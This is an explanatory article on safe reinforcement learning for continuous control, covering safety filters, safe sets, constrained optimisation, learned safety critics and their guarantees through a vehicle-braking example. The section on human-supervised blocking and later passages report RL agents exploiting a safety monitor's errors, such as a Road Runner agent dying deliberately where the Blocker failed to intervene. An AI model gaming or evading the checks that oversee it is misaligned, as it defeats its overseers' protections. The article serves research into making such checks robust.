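# How Reinforcement Learning Methods Extend and Certify Safety in Continuous Control

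## What it means for a state to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. In continuous control, the agent steers a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, whose positions, speeds and motor commands are real numbers rather than entries in a finite list. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to stay out of certain states, either while the agent learns or once it has finished. This is hard in continuous control because there are infinitely many states, so engineers can check only finitely many of them and need a way to judge whether the rest are safe.

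Five ingredients describe a task. The state is a list of numbers that suffices to predict how the system will evolve. The action is whatever the agent can set at each control step, such as a motor torque. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, often with an extra term, the disturbance, for wind, wear and errors in the model. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the reward is the number that grades each step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the usual goal as finding the policy π with the largest expected discounted return,

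J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula separates a lost point from a wrecked machine. A designer can subtract a penalty for crashes, but then a sufficiently profitable crash still pays.

A common remedy is to place a safety filter between the motors and the policy, which is trained to maximize reward. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe such a filter as a monitor that checks the policy's proposed action (the nominal action) and an intervention scheme that changes the action if it could lead to a catastrophic failure. The filter must therefore determine whether the resulting state is safe, which requires more than checking that no failure has occurred there yet.

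### A vehicle approaching a wall

The smallest example that shows why comes from Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*. A vehicle is d metres from a wall and closes on it at v metres per second. The agent sets the acceleration u towards the wall, anywhere from −5 m/s² (full braking) to 5 m/s². If it holds u fixed over a time step of 0.1 s, the equations of motion give exactly

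d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005u,  v′ = v + 0.1u.

The constraint set contains every state (d, v) that breaks no rule at the current moment. The only rule here is d ≥ 0, so the speed v does not affect whether a state is in the set.

Now suppose the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. It needs v/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres. If d is at least v²/10, full braking works. If d is any smaller, nothing works, because no permitted action sheds speed faster. The states from which the vehicle can avoid the wall for ever are therefore those with

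d ≥ v²/10,

together with all states with d ≥ 0 in which the vehicle stands still or rolls away. Hess and colleagues give the same condition with a general braking limit, v²/(2·a_max).

The state (1.5 m, 10 m/s) is inside the constraint set because the vehicle is still 1.5 m from the wall, but the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. Even under full braking, it is 0.525 m from the wall after one step and hits the wall about 0.16 s after the start, still travelling at 9.2 m/s. The state satisfies the constraint, but a collision is already unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet collided with anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

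The formula still holds with the 0.1 s time step. The margin is h = d − v²/10, where positive values mean safe. Substituting u = −5 into the two update equations gives h′ = h, so full braking keeps the margin constant at every step. Hsu and colleagues caution, however, that a discrete-time model can miss what happens between steps, as it does even in this example. If the vehicle starts 6 mm from the wall and approaches it at 0.3 m/s, the recorded distance after one step of full braking is 1 mm, with the vehicle already backing away. Between those two recorded positions, it has gone 3 mm into the wall. The condition d ≥ v²/10 excludes this starting state because it requires at least 9 mm at that speed.

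### Staying inside a set

The general idea behind the derivation is invariance. A set of states is control-invariant if every state in it has an allowed action that keeps the system in the set, so a controller can keep the system there indefinitely. A control-invariant set within the constraint set is safe for all time, and the largest such set is the maximal safe set. It has a one-line formula in the wall example but no such formula for most robots, and how to compute it is a separate field of study.

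Small control-invariant sets, by contrast, are easy to find. One example is the set of all states in which the vehicle stands still in front of the wall. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can avoid collisions by never moving, but customers may not want such a robot. The size of the set determines how much work the system can do.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inner approximation of the maximal safe set need not be control-invariant, and that the classical guarantees no longer hold if it is not. For example, every state with d ≥ v²/10 and v ≥ 5 is safe, but at (2.5 m, 5 m/s) no action keeps the vehicle in this set. Braking takes the speed below 5 m/s, and anything short of full braking leaves too little room to stop. A controller that accepts only actions leading back into the set therefore has none available. To address this,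 the paper defines broader classes of sets, which the state may leave for a limited number of steps before it returns, and pairs them with a manoeuvre that aborts the task safely.

A related distinction concerns how far ahead a controller looks. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a state initially feasible if the constrained problem the controller solves there has a solution. The state is endlessly feasible if this remains true at every later state, whichever admissible solution the controller picks. If the controller checks only that d ≥ 0 one step ahead, (1.5 m, 10 m/s) is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible, because a tenth of a second later no action can satisfy the check.

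If the maximal safe set is known, the ideal filter allows every action whose next state stays in the set and overrides the others. At (12 m, 10 m/s) the margin is 2 metres. A nominal action of u = 5 would leave the vehicle 10.975 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s, where it needs 11.025 m to stop, 5 centimetres more than it has. The filter can substitute the largest acceptable value, about 4.77, or switch to full braking. Hess and colleagues simulate the switching kind with a policy that never brakes, starting 8 metres from the wall at 6 m/s. The vehicle coasts until 3.6 metres remain, and then the filter applies full braking.

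Hsu and colleagues prove that a policy trained behind an ideal filter, without any regard for safety, can still perform as well as the best safe policy. They add that such a filter is infeasible to compute for most robots of practical interest, and this is why researchers use learning.

### Learned safe sets and their two errors

A learned safe set is the set of states that a trained model classifies as safe, whether or not anyone has proved that they are. The model is trained on states already known to be safe or unsafe, and then classifies the rest. This is a form of safety propagation, which means using states or actions whose safety is known to infer that an unchecked one is safe.

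Suppose a model has learned the wall's boundary slightly wrong, as d ≥ v²/12. At 10 m/s it classifies a distance of 8.3 metres as safe, and a vehicle that relies on it hits the wall at about 4 m/s. This is a false-safe error: the model marks as safe a state from which failure cannot be avoided. If the model had instead learned d ≥ v²/8, it would require 12.5 metres at the same speed and wrongly classify distances between 10 and 12.5 metres as unsafe. These are false-unsafe errors, and here they only cause delay. They can be more harmful, as in the earlier set with v ≥ 5, which contains no false-safe states but whose false-unsafe region still leaves the controller with no way to stay in the set.

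Labelling states as safe or unsafe takes care, because a crash depends on the policy as well as the starting state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) calls a state infeasible only if it is unsafe under every policy. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the maximum feasible region from the region in which a given policy stays safe, which is never larger. For example, a policy that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so it crashes from (12 m, 10 m/s), even though that state is safe. If the dynamics are repeatable, a trial that ends at rest in front of the wall proves that its starting state was safe, but a crash proves only that the policy failed.

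### Why labels alone settle nothing

Even if 10,000 trials were spread evenly over distances and speeds, and every label were correct, they would not determine whether a state that no trial visited is safe. One set of "truly safe" states could include that state and another could exclude it, and both would agree with all 10,000 labels. A successful trial also shows that the states it passed through are safe, but these form at most a thin curve in the plane of distances and speeds, and finitely many curves leave almost all of the plane untested. Running more trials makes the gaps smaller, but no finite number of trials eliminates them.

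Extending safety labels to unlabelled states requires an assumption. In the wall example, one might assume that more distance or less speed never makes a safe state unsafe. Then the single label "safe" at (10 m, 10 m/s) extends to the infinite region of states with d ≥ 10 and v between 0 and 10. The derivation of v²/10 used stronger assumptions, the equations of motion and the braking limit, and needed no labels. Other methods assume that nearby states behave alike, or that future states come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) state in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed the methods one by one in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* and likewise found that each theoretical guarantee rests on an assumption about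 the dynamics or on some prior knowledge. It is therefore useful to ask which assumption a method uses to extend its verdicts from the labelled states to the others, and whether that assumption holds on a real machine.

### Five grades of promise

The word "safe" covers promises of very different strength. From strongest to weakest, in terms of the wall:

- For every state, under an exact model. From any state with d ≥ v²/10 the vehicle can stop, provided that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the equations of motion hold.
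- For every state, under an assumed bound on model error. If the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the vehicle can stop from any state with d ≥ v²/8.
- With a stated probability over sampled states. If someone draws a state at random from a stated distribution, the chance that the learned set wrongly marks it as safe is at most, say, 1%.
- On average over episodes. Over many runs of the task the average amount of crashing stays below a limit.
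- Measured only. In 1,000 test runs the vehicle did not crash.

Brunke and colleagues use a coarser scale of three levels. The top level requires constraints to hold at every step and covers the first two grades. The middle level requires each constraint to hold with a given probability. The bottom level only encourages safety, and it includes limits on the expected total cost.

The second grade restricts the vehicle more so that it stays safe even with worn brakes. At 10 m/s, it requires 12.5 metres to the wall rather than 10. Hsu and colleagues call this kind of guarantee robust, meaning that safety must hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside that bound. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a vehicle that starts to brake at 12.5 metres reaches the wall at 5 m/s. Hess and colleagues stress that in real systems the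 bounds can only approximate reality, since some disturbances are unknown or change over time.

A probabilistic safety claim must specify what is random and over what period. Hsu and colleagues use the strict version, in which the whole future stays free of failure with probability at least 1 − δ, and note that others impose the condition at each step separately. If each 0.1 s step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a ten-second run is safe with probability of only about 0.90. A probability over sampled states can also understate the risk, because the 1% of errors may all lie close to the boundary d = v²/10, where a policy trained with rewards for haste will spend much of its time.

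Hess and colleagues cite estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to show through testing alone that automated driving has an acceptable failure rate.

### What an average permits

The fourth grade is the standard formulation of safety in reinforcement learning. In a constrained Markov decision process, designers define a cost alongside the reward, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. They look for the policy with the largest return among those whose expected discounted cost J_C(π) is at most a limit ℓ.

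With ℓ = 0.01 and no discounting, a policy may crash in one run out of a hundred. Because the limit also averages over starting states, the policy may crash every time from 1% of them and never from the others. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100, ten seconds in, counts as 0.37 of a crash, so the same limit allows crashes at that step in 2.7% of runs. *Feasible Actor-Critic* avoids averaging over starting states by imposing the limit separately on each one from which safety is possible.

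Averages also blur severity. Let the cost be the speed of impact. One policy nudges the wall at 0.1 m/s in every run, and another stops perfectly in 99 runs and hits the wall at 10 m/s in the hundredth. Both have an average cost of 0.1. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, want to tell such policies apart, and so they bound the probability that the cost of a run exceeds the limit, P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. Since that probability is awkward to estimate when ε is small, they enforce a stricter condition on the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost: μ ≤ ℓ and

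(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

For ε = 0.01, the average must be about ten standard deviations below the limit. They acknowledge that such a large margin shrinks the set of acceptable policies.

Two families of algorithms enforce the average limit. Lagrangian methods subtract λ·(J_C(π) − ℓ) from the return, raising the weight λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. This adjustment lags behind the policy. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different correction, illustrates how such updates may overshoot and then oscillate around the boundary of the permitted region.

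Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, instead limits each update. It estimates the return and cost of a new policy from data gathered with the old one, and it searches only among policies close to the old one, where the estimate is good. Closeness means an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, of at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after such an update satisfies

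J_C(π_new) ≤ ℓ + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below roughly 0.0007. Near the wall, where a single action can decide between stopping and crashing, ε_C will be far larger. Tangri and Calliess, whose own bound has the same form, note that it loosens as γ approaches 1 and that neither analysis accounts for the error in estimating costs from finitely many runs. CPO's theorem concerns average cost during learning and cannot be used to determine whether the state (1.5 m, 10 m/s) is safe.

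If costs are never negative, setting the limit ℓ on average cost to 0 would make the guarantee nearly absolute, because the average can be zero only when violations have probability zero. However, Zhao and colleagues report that standard algorithms such as CPO and Lagrangian methods still violate constraints in practice when the limit is zero.

### During training and afterwards

When a safety guarantee takes effect matters as much as how strong it is. Zhao and colleagues divide the field by this timing. Safety after convergence requires only that the final policy respect the constraints, while safety during training requires it of every intermediate policy too. A learner that starts with random accelerations will hit the wall many times. In a simulator these crashes are harmless and even useful, because they show where the boundary lies. On a real vehicle, the first crash may end the training.

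Keeping a system safe during training as well as afterward requires knowledge that exists before learning starts: a model of the dynamics, a policy already known to be safe, or recorded data. Methods designed to ensure safety only after training can rely on fewer assumptions and explore more widely, but Zhao and colleagues observe that they usually lose their theoretical guarantee as a result. A safety filter built from a sound model protects the system during and after training, while one that learns alongside the policy is weakest at the start, when the policy behaves worst.

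### What "scalable" can mean

Almost every paper in this field claims that its method scales, and the claim can refer to at least five different sizes.

People usually use "dimension" to mean the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values each for distance and speed has 10,000 points. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, six angles and six velocities, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of grid-based computation at about six continuous variables. The dimension of the action also matters, because a filter that rejects an action has to find another. Trying 100 values of u is trivial for the vehicle, but 100 values for each of the arm's six motor torques make 10¹² combinations.

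Network size matters when someone wants to prove something about a neural network, not just use its predictions. One common approach alternates between training a network and searching for counterexamples to it. Lunardi and colleagues write that the computation needed for this search grows exponentially with the number of neurons. CPO avoids this problem because it doesn't verify anything about individual states. Achiam and colleagues used it to train policies with thousands of parameters on simulated walking robots.

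The horizon is the number of steps a method must predict ahead. With steps of 0.1 s, stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps and stopping from 30 m/s takes 60. A filter that simulates the manoeuvre must simulate all of these steps before the next action is due. The CPO bound depends on the horizon through the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000 and multiplies the bound's (1 − γ)⁻² factor by 100.

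The number of constraints gets the least attention, yet a method that handles everything else can fail because of it. Suppose a truck is one metre behind the vehicle at (12 m, 10 m/s), travelling at 12 m/s with a driver who will not brake. The vehicle can avoid the wall by braking, or avoid the truck by accelerating, which uses only 0.4 m of the gap before it matches the truck's speed. It cannot avoid both, even though its state belongs to the exact maximal safe set of each constraint taken separately.

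## Safety classifiers and safety critics learned from experience

The neural networks used to learn safe sets can predict quite different things, and their predictions differ at the state (1.5 m, 10 m/s), from which the vehicle can no longer avoid the wall.

A classifier of present safety predicts whether a state currently breaks a rule. It correctly marks (1.5 m, 10 m/s) as safe because the vehicle has not reached the wall. A classifier of long-run safety predicts whether any policy could still prevent failure. A correct one marks the same state as unsafe because no policy can prevent the collision. A safety critic predicts the probability of a later failure if the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows a particular policy. A correct critic returns 1 for every action at (1.5 m, 10 m/s). Lower values are safer because the output measures risk rather than margin.

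A critic takes an action as input, so it can also rank the actions available in a safe state. If the policy brakes fully from the next step on, accelerating at 4 m/s² for one step at (12 m, 10 m/s) leaves enough room to stop, so the failure probability is 0. Accelerating at 5 m/s² leaves 5 centimetres too little, so the probability is 1. If the policy never brakes, both actions have a failure probability of 1, even though the state is safe. A high value may therefore reflect a poor policy rather than a dangerous state.

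### How a failure label reaches earlier states

Sensors can usually detect a failure once it has happened: the robot is on the floor, or the vehicle has touched the wall. The mistake that caused it came earlier and carries no label. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, derive the missing labels from a recursion for the discounted probability of failure:

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise Q(s, a) = γ·E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

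where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and γ is a discount factor. They fit a network to recorded transitions until the two sides of the equation agree as closely as possible. This requires no model of the dynamics.

If the vehicle coasts at 10 m/s, it covers one metre per step. States beyond the wall have the value 1. The recursion gives the state half a metre before the wall the value γ, the state at 1.5 m the value γ², and the state at 11.5 m the value γ¹², or about 0.89 for γ = 0.99. Each round of training can carry the label one step further back. The network also generalises the label to distances and speeds that no trial visited, because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The recursion does not determine this generalisation, which depends on how the network interpolates. Any resulting error also spreads backwards, because the recursion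 computes each state's value from the next state's.

Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount factor γ to limit how far back the failure signal propagates. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL* that if γ = 1 and runs end at the first failure, the value is the probability of ever failing. But for a vehicle that stays parked in front of the wall, the recursion then reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. Setting γ below 1 changes this to Q = γQ, whose only solution is 0.

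That fix can give a low discounted risk to a state from which failure is certain. At (9.9 m, 10 m/s), the vehicle is 10 centimetres short of its stopping distance, and full braking only delays the crash until step 19. The critic gives braking a risk of 0.83 with γ = 0.99, but 0.001 with γ = 0.7. With the lower γ, a filter that rejects every action above 0.1 would reject nothing until the crash was six steps away, although stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps. The recursion for the worst margin, explained in the section on computing safety backwards in time, uses the best available action instead of averaging over the policy's behaviour.

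### Labels from a human supervisor

Three years before these critics, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used labels from a person, who watched a learning agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked each action that would have led to a catastrophe. The system executed a safe action instead and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of the agent's training. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold so that it would block too much rather than too little. Because Atari games have a small set of discrete actions, this work is a precedent for continuous control rather than an example of it.

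Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong, where they had to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where they had to avoid shooting their own barriers. In Road Runner, where they had to avoid losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but not to zero.

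An earlier Blocker for Road Runner kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, and the Blocker did not intervene. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, which earned more points than going on to the second. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

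Saunders and colleagues chose these catastrophes because the agent could avoid all of them by changing course at the last moment. The wall is a harder case because a supervisor who blocks only the final action before impact steps in too late for braking to help. The labels would therefore have to come from someone who can judge stopping distances.

The other obstacle is human labour, which is the time per label multiplied by the number of catastrophes needed to train the network and by the number of frames that pass for each one. In Pong this came to 0.8 s × 120 × 166, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that good would have taken 110 days. Researchers are still trying to automate the supervisor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains the policy alongside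 an intervention agent that decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with human takeover only as a backstop.

### Filters built on a critic

Srinivasan and colleagues had the agent train its critic without a supervisor, by first practising an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm. When the agent then learns the real task, it draws several actions from its policy at each step, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε, and picks one of the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky of those it drew.

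The safety critic's estimate for an action depends on which policy acts afterwards. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so even a cautious action tends to precede a crash, and a critic trained on all this experience would label nearly every action unsafe. The critic is therefore trained on runs in which its current version already filters the actions. This makes the definition of safety circular, because an action counts as safe partly on the assumption that the filter will intervene later. If the critic is wrong about those later states, the filter won't intervene as expected.

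The 2020 experiments were all in simulation. In one task, a point had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route around them. It fell into the lava 1% of the time while learning, and it took the longer route with ε = 0.05 and the bridge with ε = 0.2. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. A hand with 24 degrees of freedom dropped the cube it was turning less often than under any competing method, although ordinary reinforcement learning became better at the task.

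The paper also includes a theorem that every policy the agent tries on the new task keeps its discounted failure probability within ε. The theorem rests on four assumptions, which are made only for the analysis and not for the experiments. The critic must be exact for every state and action the agent has experienced. Any possible transition into failure must have a probability above ε. The practice data must cover every state and action that occurs in the new task. Finally, every non-failure state must have an action that can lead to another non-failure state.

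The last assumption fails in the wall example. One step after (1.5 m, 10 m/s), a braking vehicle is at (0.525 m, 9.5 m/s). It has not crashed yet, but every action from there leads to hitting the wall. Coverage is also doubtful, because a robot that runs faster than before will reach states it never visited during practice.

Thananjeyan and colleagues gave their agent two policies, a task policy that pursues only the reward and a recovery policy trained to minimise the risk predicted by the critic. If the predicted risk of the task policy's action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded examples of violations, which an operator can stage under supervision.

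This switching complicates learning. If the task policy proposes u = 5 at (12 m, 10 m/s) and the recovery policy brakes instead, the task policy cannot learn about its own proposal from a record that shows only the braking. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the outcome under the proposed action, as if u = 5 had slowed the vehicle down. The task policy then learns in a modified environment where dangerous proposals lead to recovery manoeuvres.

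Recovery RL traded off violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Recovery RL as restricted to stable systems.

### Learning from successes and from fewer variables

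Safety is harder to judge from camera images than from distance and speed, because an image has thousands of pixels and none of them measures a safety margin. *LS³* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compresses each image into 32 numbers, called a latent state, and trains a classifier on these states using labels from success instead of failure. A latent state belongs to the safe set if the agent has already completed the task from there, on the reasoning that it can stay safe by doing the same again.

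A safe state can also appear in a run that later failed for another reason, and a plain classifier would give it a lower score because of that failure. The training target is therefore the maximum of a success label (1 if the state was part of a successful run, 0 if not) and γ times the classifier's output for the next state. This spreads success back to earlier states, as a critic does with failure. To choose an action, the agent simulates many short action sequences in a learned model and keeps those likely to avoid violations and end inside the safe set. It executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

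On a simulated task of pushing three blocks, LS³ succeeded in 65% of its training runs, compared with 43% for a learner that started from demonstrations and 47% for the same learner with Recovery RL's recovery policy. But LS³ violated constraints in 11% of runs, compared with 3% and 5% for the other two. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the other agents seldom got far enough to come near a violation. This is plausible, and it shows that a low violation rate can be a side effect of failing at the task. On a physical robot that guided a cable around an obstacle, neither of the other two learned the task, and both violated constraints more often than LS³. Earlier methods of this kind had proofs that assumed known dynamics and exact safe sets. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that using practical, continuous approximations of the sets gives up those guarantees.

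Related work compresses the state. *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region* (2021) notes that for a highly nonlinear system with many variables, neither reachability analysis (computing which states the system can get to) nor sampling can map the safe region with a feasible amount of computation. It maps a few features derived from the state instead. *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns such features from data and updates the map as the system runs, using a quadcopter as the example.

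The accuracy of a compressed description of the safe region depends on which features it keeps. In the wall example, the single number d − v²/10 is enough to determine whether the vehicle can stop in time. If the compression keeps only d, a vehicle at (12 m, 10 m/s), which can stop, cannot be distinguished from one at (12 m, 12 m/s), which needs 14.4 metres and cannot. The best possible prediction at d = 12 m is then a probability that the vehicle can stop, and these methods do describe the safe region probabilistically.

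### Missing failures, new states and exploited errors

All these methods need examples of failure, or at least of runs that did not succeed. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent cannot avoid failure entirely if it starts with no data and receives only a signal when it has failed. Researchers can still choose where the failures happen, for example in a practice environment, in old recordings or inside a learned simulator.

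Unsafe examples also become rarer as the agent improves, and a network that keeps learning may forget what earlier ones taught it. Saunders and colleagues trained a Pong agent with a large penalty for catastrophes but no Blocker, and it never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. When they switched off learning and removed the randomness from its choices, it stopped attempting forbidden actions. They concluded that the agent periodically forgot how bad the catastrophe was. A safety critic could forget in the same way if most of its new data come from safe driving.

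Relying on a trained network also assumes that the states it classifies resemble those it learned from. Reinforcement learning undermines this assumption because it changes the policy, and a new policy visits new states, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose all trials had speeds up to 10 m/s and the classifier learned the rule d ≥ v. In that range v is never less than the stopping distance, v²/10, so a test on held-back trials would find no false-safe errors. Then the policy learns to drive at 15 m/s. The rule now requires only 15 metres, but the vehicle needs 22.5 to stop. A vehicle that relies on the rule and starts braking at 15 metres hits the wall at 8.7 m/s.

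If reward favours speed, training itself pushes the policy towards the fast states that the classifier still permits, which above 10 m/s include states it wrongly labels safe. Saunders and colleagues describe their Road Runner agent as searching randomly for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies.

Even a filter's own search for a permissible action can have this effect. If every action in a state has a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a given action has a 2.3% chance of scoring below a threshold of 0.1. If the filter may draw 100 actions, as in the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the chance that at least one scores below the threshold is 90%, provided the errors are independent. A smooth network makes similar errors on similar actions, which lowers this chance, but drawing more actions still raises it. Recovery RL has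 the same problem because its recovery policy learns to choose actions with the lowest predicted risk, including those whose risk the critic underestimates.

### How errors accumulate over a run

If failures at each step are independent, a 0.1% chance of failure per step becomes about 10% over ten seconds of driving (100 steps) and 63% over 100 seconds (1,000 steps). Keeping the chance of failure over 1,000 steps to 1% would require a per-step chance of only about 0.001%.

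The steps are not independent, however. States a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a network that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next, and one wrong action can put the system among states where further errors are likely. This dependence can raise or lower the share of runs that contain an error. Suppose a critic wrongly permits an action in 0.1% of all steps, and each run lasts 1,000 steps. If all the errors fall in one run out of a thousand, the other 999 are free of errors, but if they are spread evenly, every run contains one. The per-step rate alone doesn't determine which case is closer to the truth. Training favours the second case whenever a wrongly permitted action earns more reward, because the policy learns to take that action in every run.

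### Pessimism and model uncertainty

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the critic to overestimate risk. They add a term to the usual training error that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the predicted risk of actions in the data. The two adjustments cancel for actions that are as common in the data as under the policy. This leaves extra risk for actions that the policy has begun to favour but the data lack, where a policy would otherwise exploit the critic.

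The filter draws up to 100 actions and accepts those with a predicted risk of at most (1 − γ)(ℓ − p), where ℓ is the permitted failure probability per run and p is the failure rate in the previous batch of runs. If p exceeds ℓ, the threshold is negative, so no action passes and the agent takes the least risky one drawn.

Their theorem states that, with high probability, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

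ℓ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ζ is the error from estimating p on finitely many runs and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the added risk of an action. The last term is the one from the bound for constrained policy optimisation, with the same meanings for δ and ε_C. Pessimism appears with a minus sign, so it tightens the bound. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it subtracts 100·Δ from a term of 1,400·ε_C, and Δ must be 14 times ε_C to cancel it. In five simulated tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier ones. That is a useful gain, though it leaves at least half of the failures in place.

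The extra term corrects for unfamiliar actions, but only in states the agent has recorded. In the example with the rule d ≥ v, it has no direct effect at 15 m/s, because the data contain no states at that speed.

Eisele and colleagues address unfamiliar states with Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses recorded data to train an ensemble of seven networks to predict the next state. Where the data are sparse, the networks' predictions differ and the combined prediction is uncertain. The method then trains a safety filter only inside this learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that avoids both failure and high uncertainty. If a step leads to either, the filter receives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, and the simulated run ends. The real system collects new data with the filter active, which improves the model and expands the region the filter permits.

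In simulated tests, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with three other methods. On a cart that balances a pole while driving to a target (four state variables), it failed at most once. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motor commands, it performed about as well as a Lagrangian method. A learner with no safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks. The comparison starts after Dyna-SAuR has received its initial data and the other methods have had equivalent training. The initial data consisted of 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker, the latter collected by a controller that could already keep the walker balanced.

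The filter's value estimate is still an average. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 can mean either that the system will certainly leave the permitted region in 69 steps or that it has an even chance of leaving at once or never. Eisele and colleagues stop training the filter when the average length of its simulated runs no longer improves, a rule that sets no minimum level of safety. They also report that the permitted region grew much less for the walker than for the cart, and list this slow expansion in high dimensions as a limitation.

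Disagreement within an ensemble reveals a lack of data, but not errors with other causes. Seven networks trained on a dry road, where full braking delivers 5 m/s², will agree just as closely on a wet road at the same distance and speed. Their predictions will still reflect dry-road braking because their inputs, (d, v), don't include the weather. Engineers can measure how often a finished safe set errs by testing it on fresh random states, as the section on statistical guarantees describes, but the result applies only to conditions like those of the test.

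As problems get larger, the need for data grows fastest. Dyna-SAuR's initial data, for example, increased more than a hundredfold between 4 and 17 state variables. Evaluating a trained network still takes little compute, which has allowed the approach to be used on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom and on physical robots that work from camera images. However, the approach gives no certainty that any particular state is safe. The theorem of Srinivasan and colleagues comes closest to providing it, but applies only to a critic that makes no errors. The safety of the systems actually built has only been measured, which is the weakest grade of safety.

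## Extending safety from known states to nearby ones

A trained network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, but its training sets no limit on how much the true answer can change between them. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. Let q(x) be the margin by which a state x satisfies a rule, positive when the state is safe, and suppose that

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

for all states x and y. If the agent measures a margin of m > 0 at x, the margin at y is at least m − L·‖x − y‖, which cannot be negative as long as y lies within m/L of x. A single measurement therefore certifies infinitely many states, and if L is correct, this is a proof.

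For the wall, let the distance between two states be the larger of their differences in d and v, with a metre counting as much as a metre per second. The constraint d ≥ 0 has the margin q = d, so L = 1. At (1.5 m, 10 m/s) the measured margin is 1.5, which certifies every state with d between 0 and 3 metres and v between 8.5 and 11.5 m/s. All of these states satisfy d ≥ 0, but even the slowest vehicle among them needs 7.2 metres to stop, so a collision is unavoidable from every one. The nearby states are certified only for the property that the agent measured, which here is whether the constraint holds at the present moment.

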